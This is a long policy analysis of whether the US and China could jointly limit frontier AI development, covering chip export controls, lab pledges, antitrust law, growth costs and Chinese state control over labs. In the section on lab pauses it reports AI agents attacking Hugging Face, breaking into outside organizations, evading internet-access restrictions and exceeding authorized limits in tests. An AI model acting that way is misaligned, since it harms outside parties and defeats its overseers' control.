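Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dined at Trump's Florida club in early April 2025, and the government restricted the H20 within days. He met Trump again in July, shortly before Nvidia announced that sales could resume. Administration officials linked the reversal to trade talks in which China had agreed to supply rare-earth minerals. Huang had argued for months that the ban would only strengthen Chinese chipmakers, and his lobbying probably helped, but Trump also stood to gain the minerals.

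Huang had more success with Congress in December 2025. Nvidia campaigned against a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Microsoft and Amazon, which wanted more chips for their own data centers, supported the proposal, but Congress left it out of the annual defense bill after the White House opposed it. Huang persuaded Washington more easily than Beijing, which told Chinese companies to avoid the H20 after Trump had allowed its sale.

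Nvidia was in trouble when the Commerce Department tightened the rules on November 16, 2026. On November 8, Huang had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping provide restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 after Trump lobbied its members directly.

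The timing of the new rule fits three explanations. The scandal may have prompted it, because renting chips abroad is one way around an export ban. The administration may have wanted to act before Congress, which was considering stricter chip limits, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) noted two days later. Trump may also have wanted something to trade in Shenzhen.

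Trump's help for Huang a week after the rule suggests that he still saw Nvidia's success as a national interest. But the company's influence didn't prevent the rule. Under one president, the government had tightened its policy, loosened it twice and tightened it again in 19 months. If Trump offered Xi more chips in return for limits on AI, Beijing would have little reason to expect the supply to last.

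### Labs that ask for limits

Some labs say they want the government to restrain them. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

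Neither company promised to slow down on its own, and a company risks little by asking for a law if Congress is unlikely to pass it. OpenAI's request is also compatible with preemption, since a national rule could replace stricter state ones. When OpenAI made the request, Brockman was still among the largest donors to a group that wanted light regulation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their own restraint depend on what their competitors do. In a policy adopted in 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer have to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

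On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It also doesn't prevent the companies from training larger models.

The labs have sometimes stopped work at their own expense. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the pre-release training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had exceeded its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier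 training for several weeks after its models broke into outside organizations.

These pauses provide better evidence than the essays do that a lab can hold back while its rivals continue. But each followed a failure of the lab's own systems, and continuing could have led to more damage, lawsuits or a government order. To keep a promise of restraint to China, Washington would need labs to stop training models that seemed to be working well, perhaps for years, which no lab has done.

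### Why a lab might want a law

A lab can sincerely want a rule that it would never adopt alone. Suppose two equal labs each choose whether to pause. The numbers show what the first lab gets.

| | Other lab pauses | Other lab continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 8 | 2 |
| **Lab continues** | 10 | 5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both labs continue and get 5 each, though they would get 8 each if both paused. A law can get both to pause by imposing a fine, F, for continuing. If a lab expects the government to collect the fine with probability q, pausing becomes its better choice, whatever the other lab does, once q × F is greater than 3. If the labs think there's only a 50 percent chance of enforcement, the fine has to be more than 6. If nobody expects the president to enforce the law, both labs would still continue.

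AI labs differ in size and in how advanced they are, so they may want different rules. A leading lab could welcome a cap that kept its rivals from catching up, while those rivals might see the cap as a ban on competing. Expensive audits could also drive out smaller companies. A useful test of a lab's sincerity is whether it supports a limit that would stop its own next model. By that standard, Amodei's essay was only a partial commitment, because outside evaluators can watch a lab without slowing it down.

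An American law would also leave Chinese labs free to continue. A lab that supports a cap on all its competitors could therefore oppose an American cap unless China accepted the same limit.

### Antitrust law

American labs could break antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Courts could treat a shared cap on the size of new models as such an agreement. Executives could then face prison, and customers who proved they had lost money could recover three times their losses.

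Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to let them defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Labs would face the same difficulty if they argued that competition made AI unsafe. The government has also treated an agreement to hold back technology as a violation. In 1969 it sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled.

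Antitrust law allows labs to limit AI development in some ways. Each can pause on its own, and they can lobby together for a cap on all of them, because the Supreme Court has protected joint requests to government since the 1960s. They can also develop common safety tests, which courts would probably judge by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of progress is legally riskier if the labs do it without the government.

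A president's request may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the State Department persuaded Japanese and European steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States. A consumer group sued, and a federal judge said in 1973 that the president had no power to exempt such arrangements from antitrust law. Congress then passed a law protecting the steelmakers from liability for what they had already done.

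Labs that jointly held back to honor a political commitment between Trump and Xi could face similar lawsuits. The Justice Department could say in advance that it didn't intend to sue, but customers still could, and the next administration could change its mind. The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection for voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises for national defense, though nobody has tested whether it would cover a pause in AI training. A statutory cap would largely avoid the problem, because each lab would be obeying the government instead of an agreement with its rivals.

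## How much economic growth would each government have to forgo?

A limit on AI would reduce economic growth in both countries. If AI investment in the United States merely stopped rising, US growth would probably fall by a few tenths of a percentage point, and by more if share prices dropped. A limit on only the most dangerous AI development might reduce growth much less, but nobody seems to have published an estimate for either country.

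### American investment and imported chips

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That equals about 2.4 percent of US GDP, although it includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to pass $900 billion a year by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion a year by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*.

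These totals overstate what the boom adds to growth, for two reasons. Growth depends on how much spending rises, so investment that stayed at $900 billion a year would add nothing further. GDP also counts only what a country produces at home. If a company pays $100 for a server with $80 of foreign parts, statisticians add $100 for investment and subtract $80 for imports, which leaves $20. The subtraction removes foreign production that the investment figure included, so the import itself doesn't shrink the economy.

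*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three Federal Reserve economists, estimates how much AI investment adds to US growth after imports are subtracted. It adds up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. In the last quarter of 2025, AI investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the net figure was 0.73 points, about a third of the economy's 2.1 percent growth. Even the net figures may be too high, because the categories include ordinary office computers and software.

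The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added a lot to that growth, but that imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted about as much. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which uses more American labor.

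Longer periods smooth out some of these swings. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, James Knightley of the Dutch bank ING calculated that technology investment accounted for 50 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 on the broadest definition, and 36 percent on a narrower one that subtracts imports. He settled on about a third. Estimates for 2025 varied even more. Gizmodo reported that the Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of that year to information equipment and software, while Goldman's chief economist said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the whole year.

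Goldman expects AI investment to add 0.6 points to growth in 2027, or 0.2 points excluding semiconductor investment, which official statistics undercount. A limit could reduce growth even less after a few years, because AI competes with other industries for workers and equipment. Baker (2026) noted in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses had reportedly been unable to find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centers had been falling since the start of 2025. Some of the workers building data centers could build houses or factories instead, though probably not in the first few months.

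### Household wealth

A fall in share prices could cost the United States more than the lost investment would. American households' financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and mid-2026. Knightley assumed that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and estimated that the gains were adding about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44 percent of GDP. He attributed the whole increase to AI, but some of it would have happened anyway.

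If wealth had merely stayed flat in 2026, economic growth would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point lower, according to Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026). In October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the one that followed the 1990s internet boom would destroy $20 trillion of American household wealth and cut growth by about two percentage points.

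Investors are already nervous. The four big spenders lost $900 billion in market value in one day in late October 2026, after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google's parent company and Meta were also planning to sell new shares to help pay for their spending. If investors saw a treaty as a cap on future profits, that money could be harder to raise. But if the boom collapsed by itself, the governments would forgo less growth by agreeing to a limit later.

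Most voters have little direct stake in these shares. The highest-income fifth of households holds 72 percent of the country's wealth. A president could therefore lose a lot of measured growth without taking much from the typical voter's savings, but would still face the voters who lost jobs in a recession.

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

China's official plans focus on spreading AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set a target for the use of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan is for China to have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The document doesn't include a method for measuring adoption, which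 makes it hard to check any claim that the adoption targets have been met.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, builds on the AI Plus initiative. In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for carrying out AI Plus across the whole economy and for China to lead in industrial uses of AI. It also called for stronger AI governance, so the plan leaves room for safety rules. The national legislature approved the full plan in March 2026, with a target of raising the core digital industries' share of GDP to 12.5 percent by 2030.

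The Chinese government needs new sources of growth to replace property, which is shrinking. Property and the industries that depend on it once made up perhaps a quarter of the Chinese economy. Developers sold about half as much new floor space in 2025 as in 2021, and property investment fell by 17.2 percent in 2025, according to China's National Bureau of Statistics. The government lowered its growth target for 2026 to between 4.5 and 5 percent. It still wants income per person to reach the level of a moderately developed country by 2035, which requires growth of roughly 4 percent a year.

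AI investment is too small to fill that gap. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that Chinese AI investment could rise by 48 percent that year, to 700 billion yuan ($98 billion). That increase would equal less than 0.2 percent of Chinese GDP, even before subtracting imported chips. Property investment fell by more than seven times as much. Beijing therefore has less to lose than Washington if AI investment slows now, but it is counting on AI to make factories and services more productive later. No official figure shows how much AI already adds to Chinese growth.

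### Why Chinese cities compete to invest

Chinese local governments have their own financial reason to attract AI companies. They used to raise much of their money by selling land to developers, but that revenue fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to under 5 trillion in 2024. They hope to replace some of it with taxes from AI companies. Shenzhen, for example, offers companies vouchers worth up to 500 million yuan a year to help pay for training AI models.

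Officials may also invest to win promotion. The party's central leadership appoints provincial leaders, and Li and Zhou, in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), found that those whose provinces grew faster between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted. But Shih, Adolph and Liu, in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), found no sign that the party rewarded growth when it chose Central Committee members. They found that education and ties to senior leaders mattered more. Local leaders can hardly ignore a national target for AI adoption, even if growth doesn't decide promotions.

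As a result, many places build the same thing. In July 2025 Xi complained that officials always proposed the same few projects (AI, computing power and electric cars) and asked whether every province needed to develop them. In March of that year, MIT Technology Review had reported, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. If so, a limit on compute would reduce economic output by less than you would expect from the number of data centers. But the cities that paid for those data centers would want to use them, and would press Beijing for exemptions.

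### When growth makes cheating more attractive

A government can sign a limit sincerely and later no longer want to comply. The payoffs used earlier were 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for cheating, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. If a government thinks its rival has a 75 percent chance of complying, restraint has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 4 = 3, compared with 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.75 for racing, so the government signs and intends to comply.

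Two years later, AI has become more profitable and cheating is worth 3.5. Racing is now worth 3.125, so the government would rather break its promise, even though its rival is as trustworthy as before.

| Value of cheating (T) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 3.8 | 0.91 |
| 4.0 | 1.00 |

When cheating is worth 4, restraint is worth as much only if the rival is certain to comply. Above 4, cheating is the better choice in a single round, however much a government trusts its rival. More profitable AI would probably also raise the value of mutual racing. If that value rose from 2 to 2.5 while cheating was worth 3.5, the probability of the rival complying would have to be at least 0.83 to justify restraint.

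Repeated dealings can still sustain restraint, but that also gets harder as the value of cheating rises. If it rises from 5, as in the earlier example, to 6, the weight a government must give the next round rises from a third to a half. Each government must therefore consider how tempted its rival will be in the agreement's last year as well as its first. The limit itself may add to the temptation, because training methods keep improving while it holds, so the first lab to break it could gain more from a single large run.

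The risk of accidents lowers the threshold. Suppose an attack like the one on Hugging Face convinces a government that racing will cause one point of damage at home, whatever its rival does. Its payoff then falls from 3 to 2 for cheating and from 2 to 1 for mutual racing, so the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.33. If a racing rival's accidents also do one point of damage to a country that holds back, the threshold is 0.50.

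Job losses could also make limits on AI more popular. Knightley reported that American employers had cited AI in about 113,000 announced job cuts, 24 percent of the total, although companies may blame AI to impress investors. Soto and his coauthors found in July that the effects on employment were still concentrated in a few groups. If those effects spread, voters may demand limits on how employers use AI. Such limits would reduce growth more than a limit on training would, and would do less to prevent a dangerous model.

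### What a narrow limit would save

Governments could ban the largest training runs, or models with certain dangerous capabilities, and let companies keep selling the models they already have. Most of AI Plus could continue, because factories and hospitals can use existing models. A cap on final training runs could also have little direct effect on how much computing companies do. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research, and that experiments used more of the research compute than the final training of released models. A limit on automated AI research would therefore affect more of a lab's work than a cap on final training runs.

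Studies give only a rough idea of how much growth a broad limit on AI use would prevent. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that widespread adoption could raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for a decade.

| Limit | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
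|---|---|---|
| **Most dangerous development banned, other use continues** | No published estimate | No published estimate |
| **AI investment stops rising** | 0.2 to 0.6 points of growth in 2027 | Under 0.2 points, at 2025's pace |
| **AI investment falls by half** | About 1.5 percent of GDP | About 0.25 percent of GDP |
| **Little new use of AI** | Roughly 0.07 to 1.5 points of productivity growth a year | No comparable estimate |

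The third row and the Chinese figure in the second row are rough calculations from the spending totals, before subtracting imports. The American figures don't include the effect of a fall in share prices, which even a narrow limit could cause if companies are building data centers in the hope of much better models.

How much growth a government would forgo under a narrow limit depends most on what the banned models could have done. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), examined whether AI that could replace most human labor would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They found this plausible but thought high confidence was unwarranted. A government that expected such growth would see a ban on the most capable models as giving up most of what AI could offer, even if every existing product stayed on sale. It would give up little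 by accepting the same ban if it expected growth closer to Acemoglu's estimate.

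## Can the Communist Party make Chinese AI labs obey, and could it help them cheat?

If Beijing accepted slower growth in order to limit AI, it would still have to make Chinese labs obey. It has more ways to do that than Washington, which has no statute that clearly lets it stop a lab from training a model. The Communist Party can probably make the country's few large labs follow an order it cares about. But officials designed most of their powers over AI to control what the public reads and what technology leaves the country, so they have little practice at limiting training. The same powers would help the party hide a lab's work from the United States.

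### Registration and filing

Chinese regulators mostly control AI when a company offers it to the public. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilize people has had to file details of it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. Generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 added a security assessment for chatbots and similar services with that kind of influence. In practice, companies wait for the CAC's approval before launching. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

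The tests mainly check content. Under technical guidance from 2024, a developer had to ask its model at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions. The tests don't measure how much compute a lab used. Article 2 of the 2023 rules exempts organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab could train a very large model for its own research without having to register it.

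Proposed export controls may give officials more of the information they would need to enforce a cap on training. On October 16, 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft sets thresholds for computing volume and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to The News International's *China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment*. To apply those thresholds, officials would have to find out how large each lab's models are.

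But the draft deals with technology leaving China, and it has large exceptions. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website or app, as The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reported. Officials mainly want to control the transfer of the model itself. The proposal would not stop a lab from training a larger model and keeping it in China.

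### Party cells, state shares and licenses

The party also has people inside companies. Its charter requires any workplace with three or more party members to form a cell, and Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions the cell needs to operate. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the managers make them. A cell in a private company has no such formal role, but its members could pass on orders and tell the party if a lab ignored them.

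State bodies have bought small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares, in several internet companies. In April 2021 a company backed by a CAC fund took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2023 another state-backed investor took 1 percent of a media subsidiary of Alibaba, an online shopping company that also runs a large cloud business and develops the Qwen models. These stakes let officials influence content and see some internal papers, but a director of one subsidiary might know nothing about a training run in another.

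Withholding licenses is a blunter threat. Every video game needs official approval before it can be sold in China, and regulators have twice stopped giving approvals for about nine months, in 2018 and again in 2021–22. If the government made the licenses for a lab's existing products depend on its obedience, the lab could lose most of its income over one forbidden model. The US government could try something similar, but an American company would have a better chance of blocking it in court.

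### Chips and money

Beijing can make a cap easier to enforce by influencing which chips labs buy. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, then reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September 2025 to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Chinese chipmakers now have 41 percent of the domestic market for AI processors, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Beijing can also count chips more easily when they come from companies it supervises.

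But some Chinese labs train abroad. Technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Alibaba and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rely more heavily than their rivals on overseas data centers with advanced Nvidia chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that without any overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

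This makes Washington a second enforcer. Its new rule on overseas computing took effect on November 19, and some data center operators that already serve Chinese companies need American permission to continue after February 17, 2027. An operator in Malaysia, for instance, could also tell the United States how much computing a Chinese lab had used. As the rule pushes labs to move their training back to China, Beijing will gain control over that training and outsiders will lose the ability to monitor it.

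The government also influences how labs are funded. State funds invest in AI, and local governments subsidize the computing that labs use. After Meta bought the AI agent company Manus for $2 billion, Beijing moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms, which left founders more dependent on domestic investors.

### Control over staff

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was requiring some researchers, founders and executives at private AI companies to get approval before traveling abroad. Officials chose people based on their importance to the country, not just their seniority, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. They had previously imposed such limits mainly on senior people at state companies, nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers.

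The government later told some executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on September 15 let the authorities bar citizens who break technology import and export rules from leaving China, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn how far the power went only after seeing it used.

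The most extreme pressure is detention. Under a system called *liuzhi*, anti-corruption investigators can hold officials, and people suspected of bribing them, for six months or longer without access to a lawyer. In February 2023 Bao Fan, who ran the investment bank China Renaissance, disappeared, and his company later said he was cooperating with an investigation. The best-known cases involve finance and corruption, so they don't show how Beijing would treat a lab that broke a limit on training. But an AI executive would surely think of them before refusing an order.

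### How companies have responded

| Case | What officials did | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| **Ant, 2020** | Stopped a $37 billion share sale two days before trading | Restructured the business, and its founder, Jack Ma, later gave up control |
| **Didi, 2021** | Reportedly suggested delaying a New York listing, then ordered app stores to remove its app | Listed anyway, then left the New York exchange and paid a $1.2 billion fine |
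| **Nvidia chips, 2025** | Told companies to stop buying certain models | Cut orders |
| **Manus, 2026** | Ordered Meta to unwind its purchase | Unwound the deal |
| **Humanlike AI services, 2026** | Issued rules that took effect on July 15 | ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom humanlike agents |
| **Hacking ability, 2026** | Proposed an export ban | Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive abilities |

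Ant, a payments and lending company, was about to hold the largest share sale in history when regulators suspended it. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech ten days earlier. The government was willing to hurt one of the country's most successful companies, and this also frightened investors in other technology companies.

The best example of disobedience is Didi, a ride-hailing company. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had suggested Didi postpone its New York listing. Didi went ahead, perhaps because nobody had formally ordered it to wait, and the CAC announced an investigation two days after trading began. A lab might make the same mistake if Beijing gave a limit on AI only as informal advice, though it would have less excuse after seeing Didi punished.

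Manus started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it. The Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two of its co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. Moving a company's headquarters abroad therefore may not free it from Beijing's control if its founders visit China or have families there.

The rules on humanlike services cover AI that imitates a person and forms an emotional relationship with the user. A draft from December 2025 would have made companies remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. These rules affect product design, but again they apply to what a company offers the public.

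Chinese labs have probably come closest to obeying the government on a dangerous capability in their response to the proposed ban on exporting hacking tools. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent, China's largest games company, reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, even though the Commerce Ministry had published only a draft of the ban. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private, so users can't download the full version and alter it.

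Those labs may have had their own reasons. CrowdStrike, a security company, had reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. American labs were also holding back the models most capable of hacking. Tencent could also have weakened only the public version of its model and kept a stronger one on its own machines, and outsiders testing the public version wouldn't know.

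In most of these cases, officials could check whether a company had obeyed by looking at a product, a share listing or a sale. A training run would be harder to check, because a lab can say the computers it is using are serving customers or running small experiments.

### When ministries disagree

An AI limit would affect the work of several ministries with different goals. Seven government bodies jointly issued the 2023 rules on generative AI. The CAC's April draft would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version in July required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it added the exemption for models not offered to the public. Companies and academics had criticized the draft, and officials responsible for growth had an interest in relaxing it.

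In a later dispute over games, the regulator backed down. In December 2023 it proposed limits on how much players could spend. Tencent and NetEase, another games company, together lost almost $80 billion in market value in a day. Within weeks, Reuters reported that the government had removed an official responsible for the industry, and the draft rules disappeared from the regulator's website. If a cap on AI caused a similar fall in share prices, ministries would probably press Xi to loosen it.

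Xi can settle such disputes when he pays attention to them, and in 2023 the party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to coordinate policy from above. But an agreement with the United States would require hundreds of technical decisions, such as whether two connected training runs count as one, and Xi can't make them all himself. The conflict could arise even within one ministry, because the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, is both promoting AI investment and helping to develop AI safety standards.

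### Local officials and hidden computers

Local governments want the tax revenue and investment that AI brings, so some may protect a lab from Beijing. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful comparison because miners, like AI labs, fill large buildings with computers that use a lot of electricity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell to zero that July and August but was back to 22 percent in September. The estimates rely on miners' internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so the true share probably never reached zero. Many miners kept operating despite a ban that the central government took seriously.

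In at least one city, the top official had helped hide the computers. Xiao Yi, the party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, supported a cryptocurrency mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. He had officials falsify statistics and reclassify the power it used. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for this and for taking bribes. His punishment should deter others, but Beijing had missed a very large user of electricity for years.

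A large AI training run would be harder to spread across small sites than Bitcoin mining, which works well on separate machines. Labs usually train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Local evasion is therefore less likely if the limit on compute is very high than if it is low.

### What happened when China limited gaming

China's limits on children's gaming are the best-studied case of Beijing ordering technology companies to restrict their own products. From November 2019, companies had to check players' identities and stop those under 18 from playing for more than an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays. In September 2021, the government tightened the limit to one hour a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

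In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) compared heavy gaming in China in the 11 weeks before the 2019 rule with the 11 weeks after it. They defined heavy gaming as playing for more than four hours a day, six days a week. Their data covered 7.04 billion hours of play across about 2.4 billion player profiles, and came from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build and track games.

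Heavy players made up 0.77 percent of profiles in an average week before the rule and 0.88 percent afterwards. The odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14, well short of the doubling that the researchers had decided in advance would matter in practice. Heavy play rose more in Russia, Sweden and Poland over the same weeks, so the researchers didn't conclude that the rule had backfired. They also followed 10,000 individual profiles and found no reduction in heavy play among them. The share of heavy players also rose after the 2021 rule, from 0.44 to 0.59 percent.

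These figures are weaker evidence of disobedience than they first appear, because Unity's data doesn't include ages. Tencent said that children accounted for only 6.4 percent of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2020. Suppose children made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data. If the rule had stopped every one of them, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77 to about 0.72 percent:

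0.77 × (1 − 0.064) ≈ 0.72

The actual increase was twice that size, so a rise among adults could have hidden complete obedience by children. Zendle and colleagues said they couldn't rule this out, but they thought the most plausible explanation was that the policy didn't work. They also noted that Unity's customers are mostly small developers. Children may have switched from Tencent's games, where the company checked identities, to small games whose makers didn't.

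Survey data suggests that the 2021 rule worked. In *Restricting Video Games in China*, the economist Zhejian Wang compared high-school students just under and just over 18, before and after the change. He estimated that the rule cut minors' daily internet use by 56 minutes. The sample is small, with fewer than 1,000 people of high-school age in each wave, and teenagers may not admit to breaking the rule. Wang cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors got around the login checks with their parents' accounts. His study of mobile app data, *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, also found that people used gaming apps less after the rule.

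The two sets of results are compatible if large companies obeyed, small ones often didn't, and many children borrowed an adult's identity. A cap on the largest training runs would apply to perhaps a dozen labs, which are more like Tencent than a small game studio, so enforcement might be fairly strong. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be harder to enforce if thousands of small companies could achieve those capabilities by modifying a model that anyone can download.

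### What the intelligence law requires

If the Communist Party can make a lab stop training, it can also order the lab to continue in secret. Secret training directed by the state counts as a state project, so it makes China's promise less complete. American officials often cite China's National Intelligence Law as evidence that no Chinese company could refuse such an order.

The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep any secrets they learn about it (Article 7). Intelligence agencies can require them to give necessary help (Article 14). Officers can also enter restricted sites, read files and take over buildings or communications equipment, and anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days in detention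 or a criminal charge. The legislature amended the law in 2018 but kept the power to require help, according to China Justice Observer (2020).

Scholars disagree about how much these articles compel. Tanner (2017) argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the articles turned a duty to protect China from spies into a duty to help China's own intelligence agencies. He pointed out that the law gives people no right to refuse and doesn't define "intelligence work" or "obstruction," so an officer might treat a simple refusal as a crime.

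Jeremy Daum, who translates and studies Chinese law at Yale, replied in a 2024 essay that Article 7 probably never obliged companies to gather information. He noted that the article has no penalty of its own, since the law punishes only obstruction. Article 7 also requires help only in accordance with the law, which could include China's rules on personal data. Article 11, which gives the clearest description of what the agencies should collect, concerns threats to China that involve foreigners. Gu Bin, a law professor in Beijing, similarly argued that intelligence work under the law must be defensive.

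The wording of another statute gives Daum some support. The 2014 Counterespionage Law stated that people and organizations "may not refuse" to provide evidence in a spying investigation, as China Justice Observer (2020) summarized it. The intelligence law, passed three years later, did not include that phrase. Lawmakers also removed "enterprises" from its list of those who had to help, although Tanner doubted that this would protect companies much.

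This disagreement matters less for an AI agreement than for, say, a European country deciding whether to buy Huawei's telephone equipment. Daum himself accepted that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the law meant. Article 77 of the 2015 National Security Law, which requires citizens and organizations to assist the security agencies and the military, is also a more obvious basis than the intelligence law for ordering a lab to train a model. And the party could get most of what it wanted by offering a lab money and chips.

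The secrecy rules may do more damage to trust than the duty to help. A researcher who told foreign inspectors about secret work for the intelligence agencies would be breaking Article 7. Since 2023, China's definition of espionage has included illegally providing documents or data related to national security, even if they aren't state secrets (*Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, China Daily, 2023). Officials now also have a category of "work secrets" for less sensitive information whose release could be harmful, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025). An honest lab worker could easily be afraid to answer an inspector's routine question about computing.

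### Military–civil fusion

China's policy of military–civil fusion is meant to let the armed forces use civilian technology and civilian industry use military research. Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to run it. The government's AI plan that year called for fusion in AI. Officials have used the term less since the US began to sanction companies for taking part in the policy, but the government still has the same aim.

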